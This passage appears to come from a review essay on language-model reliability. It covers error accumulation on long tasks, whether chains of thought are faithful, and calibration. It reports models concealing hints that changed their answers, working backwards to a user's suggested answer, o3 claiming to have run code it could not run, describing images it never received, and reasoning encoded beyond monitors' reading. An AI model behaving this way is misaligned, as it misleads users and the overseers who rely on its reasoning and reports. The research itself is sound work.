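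P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 0.01 and n is 100, this gives 37%. With 1,000 tokens, it falls to about 0.004%. LeCun concludes on one of his slides that language models of this kind are "doomed".

The formula assumes that errors are independent, that they are equally likely at every point, and that a model can never recover from one. Under these assumptions, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, calculate how long a task can be before the success rate falls to s. If p is the probability of getting each step right, the length is about

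H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.9% accuracy that rises to 693 steps. The argument therefore doesn't set a fixed limit on the length of a task. A small improvement in accuracy, which might hardly show on a test of short questions, can make a model reliable over much longer tasks.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved all five room-swap documents. If an error in any of its 27,661 tokens could ruin the answer for good, it would have to make no more than about one error per 40,000 tokens to solve even half of them. So it must either make such errors very rarely or correct some of them.

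Whether an error is permanent depends on the task. In the aperiodic tier of StateBench, a mistake about x disappears when x receives a new value. In the shell game, a mistake persists, because applying the same swap to two different arrangements always leaves them different. In one extreme case, a model with Lee's exact-state layer misread event 278 in a list of 43,687, and all 43,410 arrangements from that point on were wrong.

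A model that reasons in text can still go back and check a step. In Lee's test with 64 rearrangements, Qwen3.8-27B gave the right final arrangement in 24 of the 25 problems, but wrote every intermediate arrangement correctly in only 23. In one problem, then, it reached the right answer despite an earlier mistake, an outcome that LeCun's formula counts as a failure.

### When a model reads its own mistakes

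The assumption that errors are independent can also fail because one error makes the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total.

Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error when it answered directly. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would have stayed above 50% until turn 69. Larger models went more turns without an error than smaller ones, although the task required no extra knowledge.

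Accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so carrying old errors forward does not alone explain the decline. The growing length of the text might have caused it, or the model's earlier mistakes might have made new ones more likely.

To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier answers in the conversation. When every earlier answer was correct, large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect at turn 100. As the share of wrong answers in the history increased, their accuracy at turn 100 fell. Making the models larger helped with long conversations but did not reduce this effect, which the researchers call self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation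 of a text will tend to follow a series of errors with another error. This resembles the snowballing that Zhang and colleagues found after a wrong "yes" or "no".

Training models to reason solved the problem, while asking them to check their answers or write out their reasoning did not fully solve it. Qwen3 models with their thinking mode turned on were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the share of errors in the history, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce a correct result instead of a likely continuation, or the software may help by removing the reasoning from earlier turns. The models' reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers.

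This is good evidence that self-conditioning is not inherent in transformers, but it comes from one family of models released in 2025. The experiment also tested only mistakes in earlier turns. A mistake in the middle of a long chain of thought stays in the model's context while it generates the rest, and the experiment doesn't show how often a reasoning model recovers from that.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, neither DeepSeek-V3 nor Kimi K2 could add more than six. With reasoning, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. The gap between these models is much larger than short tests would suggest. But adding numbers is an easier kind of problem than the shell game because the order doesn't matter. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that a model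 could in principle do much of the work in parallel.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known claim that reasoning models break down on long tasks comes from Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested models including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four kinds of puzzle whose size could be increased. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves n disks between pegs one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. It takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size both got almost nothing right. Near that point the reasoning models also began to write less, though they were well below their limit of 64,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues saw this as a fundamental limit on reasoning. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose acknowledgments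 credit Claude Opus with most of the writing, replies that the tests confused reasoning with the ability to type out a long answer, that some of the puzzles had no solution, and that a long solution is not necessarily hard to find. The objection about length is clearly right for large towers. With 15 disks, the shortest solution has 32,767 moves, which leaves fewer than two tokens per move. The objection is weaker for ten disks, where 1,023 moves leave about 60 tokens each. Sinha and colleagues argue that the models knew the method, since they followed it correctly for many moves before making a mistake. An error rate of 0.1% per move would spoil about 64% of the ten-disk solutions. Neither reply fully explains why the models wrote less as the puzzles became harder.

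### What would settle the question

A better test would use the S5 problem, give the model enough room to finish, and require it to write the arrangement after every swap. Researchers could then find the first wrong line in each answer. They would need far more than five documents at each length, and they would need to count wrong answers and unfinished ones separately.

If the model stops writing full arrangements and starts to skip ahead, the theorems still hold, but training has not taught it to use the method they describe. If it writes every line and makes errors at a constant low rate, its failures on long inputs are accumulated slips, and a lower error rate would let it handle longer inputs. If the error rate rises, researchers could check whether earlier mistakes are the cause by replacing the earlier lines with correct ones, as Sinha and colleagues did with their running totals.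 If the rate still rose, that would suggest that the model has trouble finding the latest arrangement in a long text, a difficulty that the idealised attention in the proofs doesn't have.

Comparing the soluble and general tiers of StateBench would also help. A model that answers directly should do worse on swaps than on additions when inputs are long. If a model writes down every value, each update is a small local change in both tiers, so the difference should mostly disappear. A large remaining gap would suggest that the model isn't relying on what it writes.

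Such tests require access to the written steps. Shojaee and colleagues used Claude and DeepSeek for most of their experiments because OpenAI's reasoning models did not show their steps. Even with full access, researchers would still have to show that the model used the steps it wrote to reach its answer.

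## Whether the steps a model reports are the steps it took

The steps a model writes show how it reached its answer only if they are faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as the extent to which the written steps correspond to the mechanisms that produced the answer.

A chain of thought can affect the answer because it comes first, unlike an explanation written afterwards, such as GPT-4's false factorisation of 9677.

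### How Claude adds 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing any steps. The network does two calculations at the same time. One adds rough values, near 36 and near 60, to get a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to get a sum ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

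When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, its explanation was that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the researchers had traced a different one. The explanation is enough for a user who only wants to check the sum, because it is a valid proof that the answer is 95, but it would mislead someone trying to predict which sums the model will get wrong.

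*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how the tracing works. The neurons in each layer's small network are hard to interpret because each one takes part in many unrelated tasks, so the researchers trained a substitute for these networks. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million units, called features, of which about 235 were active at a typical token. The researchers labelled features by looking at the texts that activated them. For a given prompt, they calculated how much each active feature contributed to later ones and dropped the weak connections, which left a graph leading from the prompt to the answer.

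Because the graph describes the substitute model, the researchers tested it by intervening in the original. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98. The tens digit was still right, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9, which is good evidence that the network handles size and last digit separately. But when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, the model answered 91 instead of the 92 that 6 + 6 would predict, so the graph leaves something out.

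The method has other limitations. The substitute reproduced the original networks' output with an error of 21.7%. The graphs take as given which earlier tokens the model attends to, and do not explain why. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases. The addition example therefore shows that a model can describe a method it did not use, but provides little evidence of how often this happens.

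### Working backwards from a suggested answer

A chain of thought can also misdescribe the computation. Lindsey and colleagues gave the same model a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which it couldn't work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had no access to one. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, but the researchers note that their method could have missed one.

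In another version, the user claimed to have calculated by hand that the final answer was 4. The step after finding the cosine was to multiply it by 5, so the model divided 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine.

When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's working changed to arrive at the new one. In an easier problem that needed the square root of 0.64, the model found the correct root whatever the user suggested. This comparison is stronger evidence than the graph because it depends only on what the model wrote, not on how the researchers labelled its features.

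### Planted hints

Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a biased prompt, such as one that attributes an answer to an expert, could change a model's answer without the bias appearing in the chain of thought.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a team at Anthropic led by Chen developed this into a larger test. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a planted hint. If a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. The result is a rate:

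faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. He used 498 questions from MMLU, a general exam, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times across the five hints below, and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases.

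| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gives this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone found this answer by unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

Models more often mentioned hints that involved breaking rules than hints that appealed to authority or consistency. The rate at which individual models mentioned hints ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had almost no relation to model size.

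These percentages depend heavily on how researchers run the test. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, almost double Anthropic's. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, got 59% for the same model with a similar test. Young suggests that the difference may come from his more explicit hints, changes to the model, and his judge, Claude Sonnet 4, accepting a broader range of acknowledgements. Classifying his own data differently raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. A single percentage therefore can't describe how faithful a model is, but each study found many cases in which a hint changed the answer and the reasoning didn't mention the hint.

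Users who see only the final answer learn even less. Young searched for words related to the hint and found them in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Keyword search is a crude measure because a model can mention the professor in a hint without admitting that the hint changed its answer. Still, the gap appeared in all 12 models.

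*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that an account may be incomplete without being unfaithful. A transformer does many things in parallel, and a short text has to leave most of them out. This is a fair criticism of tests that check only whether the model mentions the hint. It doesn't apply to the cosine of 0.8 or the carried 1, because in those examples the model reported a step it didn't take. The paper also warns that developers could train models to mention hints, which might raise the score without making the rest of the account more accurate.

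Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* found unfaithful reasoning without them. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two opposite questions and supports it with different arguments. For example, a model might answer "yes" to both "Is river A longer than river B?" and "Is river B longer than river A?" Reasoning models did this less than ordinary ones but were not entirely faithful either.

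### Invented actions and missing images

A model can also report an action it never took. In 2025 the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code that it had no way of running. Such claims are easier to check than claims about reasoning, because the software around a model can log every tool the model uses.

Models also describe pictures they have not received. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes a test with missing images. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card shows that OpenAI still runs the earlier card's deception tests on newer models.

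*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) studied this failure in several companies' models. The researchers wrote questions about images in 20 categories, such as medicine and science, and sent them without any image. A reply counted as a "mirage" if it described visual details without expressing doubt or noting that the image was missing. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, did this more than 60% of the time on average. With the extra instructions that evaluators often add to prompts, most models did it 90% to 100% of the time.

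The invented details included licence plates and expiry dates. Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose patients from five kinds of medical image, 200 times for each kind, without supplying the images. It diagnosed disease far more often than good health, and among the most common diagnoses were melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could therefore receive an alarming diagnosis that wasn't based on any image.

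The descriptions often came with correct answers. Without images, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on six standard tests of visual understanding. Asadi and colleagues then trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it outperformed all the leading models they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than ten percent on average. Its written explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

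### Where the false accounts come from

Models may learn to describe their methods from human writing, which is how Lindsey and colleagues explain Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer about the carried 1. Many texts explain addition by carrying, but none describe the parallel calculations inside the model. On this account, the model learned to add through adjustments that reduced its errors and learned to explain addition by imitating explanations, and nothing in training required the explanation to match the method. Lindsey and colleagues didn't trace the explanation back to its training text, but its match with the school method makes their account plausible.

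*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) gives a related explanation for the missing images. It points out that in training, a question about an image always comes with the right image, so the model never sees an example in which the image is absent. Let L(θ) be the training loss of a model with parameters θ, and let G(θ) be zero if the model makes no use of the image. The paper calls a model a mirage solution if

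G(θ) = 0 and L(θ) ≤ min L + ε

where min L is the lowest loss any setting of the parameters achieves and ε is a small number. Such a model ignores images and still does almost as well in training as the best possible model. More data of the same kind would not help, because it would not separate the two. When the image is missing, the model fills the gap with what such images usually contain. People tend to publish medical images that show something notable, which would explain the excess of disease.

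The paper presents this as a hypothesis. The success of the text-only X-ray model supports the main premise, that a model can often do well using only the question, without the image.

Another possible explanation is that models are rewarded for correct final answers, which gives them no reason to describe their methods accurately. The evidence for this is mixed. Young reports that when reinforcement learning taught models in the Anthropic study to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. But the same study found that training on final answers made models modestly more faithful, though the improvement levelled off. Chua and Evans also found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a hint far more often than DeepSeek's ordinary model, which did so only 7% of the time. Rewarding final answers evidently allows unfaithful reasoning but doesn't seem to cause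 it.

Chua and Evans suspect a different kind of reward. Developers often train assistants with a reward model, a separate network that scores replies, and an additional experiment by Chua and Evans suggests that this makes replies less faithful. If a reward model gives higher scores to answers that look well argued, the assistant could learn to leave out the professor's opinion and give a reason that seems independent of it. This might also help explain why the models in Young's test mentioned hints in their reasoning but not in their answers, though Young didn't test this.

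Deleted reasoning could explain some of the invented actions. The software that runs reasoning models may delete the reasoning from earlier turns, as Sinha and colleagues noted for Qwen3. If a user then asks how the model got its answer, the model has to reconstruct a method from the answer alone. This could apply to a model like o3, which reasons at length before it replies. Deletion can't explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku reported carrying the 1, because that model had written no reasoning. It also can't explain a chain of thought that omits a hint, since the hint is still in the prompt.

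The last explanation is that a model has little access to its own computation. The addition case fits this well, because the model used one method accurately and then described another. The model does have some access, since the same study found features that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. But limited access does not explain Young's results, where the model wrote about the hint in its reasoning, which it could read back, and still left the hint out of its final answer.

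### Tasks that need the written steps

Most of these failures involve steps the model didn't need to write. A model can adopt an answer attributed to a professor in a single pass, without working anything out. The AI research organisation METR argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that written reasoning should be more revealing when a model can't do the task without it.

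METR tested this with mathematics problems too hard for the models to solve and 131 clues of varying difficulty. One clue gave the answer as 4002 plus the number of characters in a line of Latin filler text. A model has to count the line's 54 characters to get the answer, 4056. For each clue, METR measured how much probability a model gave to the right number when it had to interpret the clue without writing anything. If the probability was 1% or less, METR classed the clue as requiring written reasoning.

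METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B. In 21,272 runs with clues that required written reasoning, it found only three in which a model plausibly left out both the main steps and any mention of the clue.

This result uses what METR calls relaxed faithfulness. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2" and the model writes that it dreamed it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. METR counts this as faithful in the relaxed sense because the model wrote out the arithmetic, even though it invented the dream. Under the strict definition, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. Difficult tasks thus seem to make models write out the calculation, but a model can still give a false account of where the numbers came from.

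METR also had to write an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. The prompt may have made the models mention the clues more often.

Even unfaithful reasoning helped an observer tell whether a model had used a clue. METR gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, and asked it whether the model being tested had used one. o3 detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly identified 96.2% of those that did not.

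An earlier study by Emmons and colleagues, which covered only Gemini, found that reasoning was easier to monitor when the model needed it. The models rarely followed complex hints, and when they did, they worked through them openly. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* describes a similar test on newer models from several developers, with the same main result.

The same argument applies to the shell game. In Lee's tests, Qwen3.8-27B could rarely combine even two rearrangements without visible reasoning but usually could with it, so it probably relied on the arrangements it wrote down. A reader therefore has more reason to trust them than a model's explanation of a two-digit sum. But people may be unable to follow the reasoning in text that a model relies on. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that models can encode reasoning in ordinary-looking text that people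 can't interpret, and METR accepts that nothing guarantees readable reasoning.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The most direct way to test whether a model uses a written step is to change the step and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' chains of thought short or inserted mistakes into them, and Young reports that the effect on the answer varied widely between tasks. Repeating this on shell games of increasing length would show whether models depend more on the text as the task gets harder. If a model still gives the right final arrangement after someone alters the previous line, it is getting the answer from somewhere other than that line.

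To test the effect of lost reasoning, researchers could ask a model how it got an answer, once with its earlier reasoning still in the conversation and once with that reasoning deleted, and check the actions it claims against a log of tool calls. If invented actions were common without the reasoning but rare with it, the deletion would be the likely cause. To test the effect of rewards, researchers could train two copies of a model, rewarding both for correct answers but also penalizing one for claims that contradict the log. They would have to test both copies on tools not used in training, in case the penalized copy had only learned to avoid certain phrases.

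It is harder to test whether a model has access to its own computation, because researchers need to know which method it actually uses. They could train two copies of a network to add in different ways, one by carrying and the other by combining an estimate with the last digit, and confirm the difference by intervening inside each. Neither copy's training should include descriptions of its own method. If both copies then reported carrying the 1, their explanations would probably come from their training text. If each described its own method, the descriptions would have to depend on something inside the network.

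## Whether models can tell when they do not know

If Ackermann and Emanuilov are right that a model can't detect gaps in its knowledge, rewards can't teach it to abstain at the right times. The incentive view therefore depends on the model having some signal that separates the questions it can answer from those it can't.

### Four kinds of signal

The simplest signal is the probability a model gives to its answer. This is easy to interpret when the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. But in ordinary text, the model divides the probability among "Washington", "George Washington, the first US president" and every other way of writing the same answer.

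Checking whether repeated answers agree avoids this problem. Researchers ask the same question many times, group the answers by meaning, and measure the largest group. When a chatbot gives three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, the disagreement clearly suggests that it doesn't have the date. But this method misses errors that a model makes consistently. DEEPSEEK contains one D, but DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three in all ten attempts, so its most common answer was wrong.

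A model can also state its confidence, usually as a percentage. Finally, researchers can train probes to look for a signal in the hidden states, as Tang and colleagues did with the boxes. If a probe succeeds, the hidden states contain the information, but the model may not be using it.

A good signal must be calibrated and must also rank right answers above wrong ones. A common measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, so its confidence doesn't help it decide when to abstain. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), training a model only to reduce its calibration error brought the error close to zero, but accuracy fell to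 25% and the model was nearly guessing at random.

### Early tests of self-prediction

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters, mostly before any post-training. The largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, but both accuracy and calibration fell when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above". Even the largest model chose that option too rarely. Picking the best option is thus easier than recognising that every option is wrong, and abstaining is more like the second task.

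The researchers also had models judge their own answers. A prompt might list five answers the model had given to "Who was the third president of the United States?", two of them Thomas Jefferson, and then ask whether James Monroe was correct. When the largest models rated an answer as more than 50% likely to be true, it was right far more often than their answers were overall. Seeing the other answers helped with short questions, but less with code and mathematics. Without solved examples in the prompt, the ratings were poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%.

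In a third experiment, the model had to predict how likely it was to answer correctly before proposing an answer. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and trained the model, with an extra output, to predict what share would be right. The table gives the AUROC of these predictions for the largest model. The second column of figures comes from training on the first four tasks.

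| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Completing a story | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Mathematics word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Predictions learned from trivia were better than chance on every other task, but only slightly on some. They were also poorly calibrated on new tasks, where the model was mostly underconfident.

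To check whether the network had only learned which questions are hard for any model, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability that were pretrained on different data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own results than the other's, so the predictions seem to contain a little information about the particular model.

The next generation of models was better calibrated on multiple-choice questions. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that on practice questions for the United States medical licensing exam, GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

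### Confidence after post-training

Post-training can make a model's probabilities less reliable without removing useful information about which answers are likely to be right. Kadavath and colleagues found that assistants trained on human feedback appeared very badly calibrated. Raising the temperature setting, which spreads probability more evenly over the options without changing their order, largely corrected the problem, and the same temperature worked on three tests. Training had evidently exaggerated the differences in probability between the options.

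*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found a similar pattern in agreement between answers. If 70% of a calibrated model's answers to a question mean the same thing, that answer should have a 70% chance of being right. Pretrained models came close to this when they answered without a chain of thought, even those with fewer than a billion parameters. The paper also compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The pretrained version and one fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than one that had also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The paper attributes this difference to the training loss, which rewards accurate probabilities in the first two kinds of training but not in DPO.

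This damage is also largely reversible. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 20 percentage points after DPO. Adjusting the temperature reduced it to 11 points, and further fine-tuning reduced it to about 2.

Stated confidence remains unreliable in some current models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average but was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was nearly calibrated in the ordinary version of the test and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions, and two gave better probability estimates than the human tester. Newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

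The gap is much larger on much harder problems. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) describes a model that estimated its chances of resolving 87 open conjectures in geometry. Its average estimate was 62%, but it solved only nine, or 10%. Giving every problem a 50% chance would have produced a lower average squared error. The estimates were more useful for ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved three of the eight problems it rated at 80% to 89%, compared with two of the 42 it rated at 50% to 59%. The ranking could therefore help someone decide which proofs to attempt first, although the percentages themselves are unreliable.

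Training can make a model's stated confidence more accurate. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that after such training, the model expressed low confidence in most of its wrong answers, and its reasoning was no less accurate. The training seemed to mainly change the later layers, which became better at translating a signal from pretraining into stated confidence. This suggests that a model may have information about its likely errors even when the confidence it states is too high.

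### Known names and a default of declining

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the source of such a signal in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and checked each answer against a database. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break a hidden state into features, only a few of which are active at once.

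Some features were active almost only for known entities, and others almost only for unknown ones. The most general of these were in the middle layers and made this distinction for all four types of entity. One feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", while another responded to the made-up names "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

Ferrando and colleagues then changed the strength of these features while the chat version of the model responded to 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" feature in the smaller Gemma model made it decline almost every question. Strengthening the "known" feature made it decline slightly less often, and removing the "unknown" direction from the network's weights made it decline much less often. The model normally declined a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but it made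 up an answer when the "known" feature was strengthened. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

The "unknown" feature also interferes with recall. Strengthening it made the later parts of the network that normally retrieve facts about the name attend less to that name.

The researchers found the features in the pretrained model, but the same features affected how often the chat model declined to answer. Apparently, the network learned to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar names during pretraining, and post-training then used that distinction. The incentive view requires an internal difference of this kind. However, the chat model's answers about its own knowledge did not reflect the difference well. When asked whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones, and strengthening the features changed this only a little.

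Lindsey and colleagues found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". When a user asked the same thing in conversation, it said it couldn't find a sports figure of that name. The tracing suggests that the conversation format itself activates a group of "can't answer" features, and that an unfamiliar name activates them further. Features for known names and answers suppress the "can't answer" features. Claude therefore seems to decline by default and to answer only when something in the question is familiar enough.

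The researchers tested this by changing the features directly. Activating the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. Suppressing the same features in a question about Michael Jordan sometimes produced replies such as "Underspecified". But activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, so the researchers had probably found only part of the mechanism.

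### When familiarity is misleading

The same mechanism may explain how a model makes up an answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper for him too. The model had apparently recognised his name without recalling a paper he wrote, so the signal that should have prevented a guess was too weak.

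A model can also recognize a name but get a fact about it wrong. The forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* reports that the small Gemma model, prompted in Arabic, confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. Changing the features for known entities still affected its answers in the usual way. Conversely, an "I don't know" feature can become more active even when the model can normally answer the question. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, describes this happening when a prompt led a model to play a young child.

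These cases partly support Ackermann and Emanuilov, since the features respond to familiar patterns and are not directly connected to the truth. But their broader claim, that a transformer has no internal basis for deciding when to abstain, is hard to reconcile with Ferrando and colleagues' experiments. Unfamiliarity is a good reason to abstain when a name is invented, but familiarity with a famous name is a less reliable sign that the model can answer an obscure question about it.

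### Answers the network contains but does not give

A network may also contain information about the right answer when it gives a wrong one. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) summarises the early work on this. Azaria and Mitchell predicted from hidden states whether a model's output was likely to be false, and Burns and colleagues found a signal of truth without labelled examples. Li and colleagues then strengthened a signal of this kind while a model was writing.

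Ferrando and colleagues found a signal of this kind in a small Gemma chat model. Among questions that the model answered instead of declining, a single feature, measured just before the answer began, distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, this feature is active in sentences about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. The network may therefore use the same feature for facts that nobody has disclosed and facts that it can't recall. But in about a quarter of pairs containing one right and one wrong answer, the wrong one would look safer, so a model relying on this feature alone would still make many mistakes.

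Researchers can also easily overestimate how much knowledge a model hides. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) notes that many papers now claim models know more than they show, and cites Orgad and colleagues among others. It gives the example of a model that answers "yes" to every question and gets exactly half of them right. A probe might do much better. But the model might also give "yes" a higher probability when "yes" is correct, in which case moving the threshold between the two answers would recover the knowledge without a probe. A fair test of hidden knowledge should therefore compare the probe with the output probabilities as well as the final answers.

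### Neurons associated with hallucination

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for individual neurons that are active during fabrication. They asked six models trivia questions ten times each and, for each model, selected 1,000 that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without declining. For every neuron, they measured

contribution = ‖output of the neuron‖ / ‖output of its layer's small network‖

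where the double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers treated as a vector. They averaged this over the tokens that contained the answer. A classifier then learned to detect hallucinations from these values, with a penalty that reduced most neurons' weights to zero. The neurons left with positive weights, which they call H-neurons, made up less than 0.1% of the total.

The table compares the accuracy of the classifiers with that of classifiers using the same number of random neurons. The test sets contained equal numbers of hallucinated and faithful answers, so chance is 50%.

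| Model | Trivia: H-neurons | Trivia: random | Invented things: H-neurons | Invented things: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 78.4% | 61.7% | 91.1% | 80.9% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 81.0% | 61.1% | 86.6% | 57.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9% | 62.0% | 71.9% | 56.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6% | 65.2% | 95.9% | 58.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% | 56.1% | 43.1% | 50.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 68.4% | 96.7% | 69.6% |

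The questions about invented things included one about who makes "volor pri octacap", a medicine that doesn't exist. The results look strong for most of the models, though for Llama-3.1-8B the H-neurons did worse than chance. But the only faithful reply to such a question is to decline or challenge it, so the classifier may partly be detecting the difference between a refusal and an answer. That could also explain why even random neurons did well for Mistral-7B.

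To see what the neurons do, Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activity by factors between 0 and 3. Increasing it generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading text, give up correct answers when a user objected, and obey harmful instructions. The researchers conclude that the neurons encode a tendency to comply with whatever the user seems to want, which would mean that the neurons don't record what the model doesn't know.

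Gao and colleagues also argue that the neurons arise in pretraining. Classifiers trained on the post-trained models still distinguished right from wrong answers in the corresponding pretrained models, and post-training generally changed these neurons' weights less than those of other neurons. This is good evidence that the signal exists before post-training, but weaker evidence that pretraining causes an assistant to guess, because post-training can change how the rest of the network responds to a neuron without changing the neuron itself.

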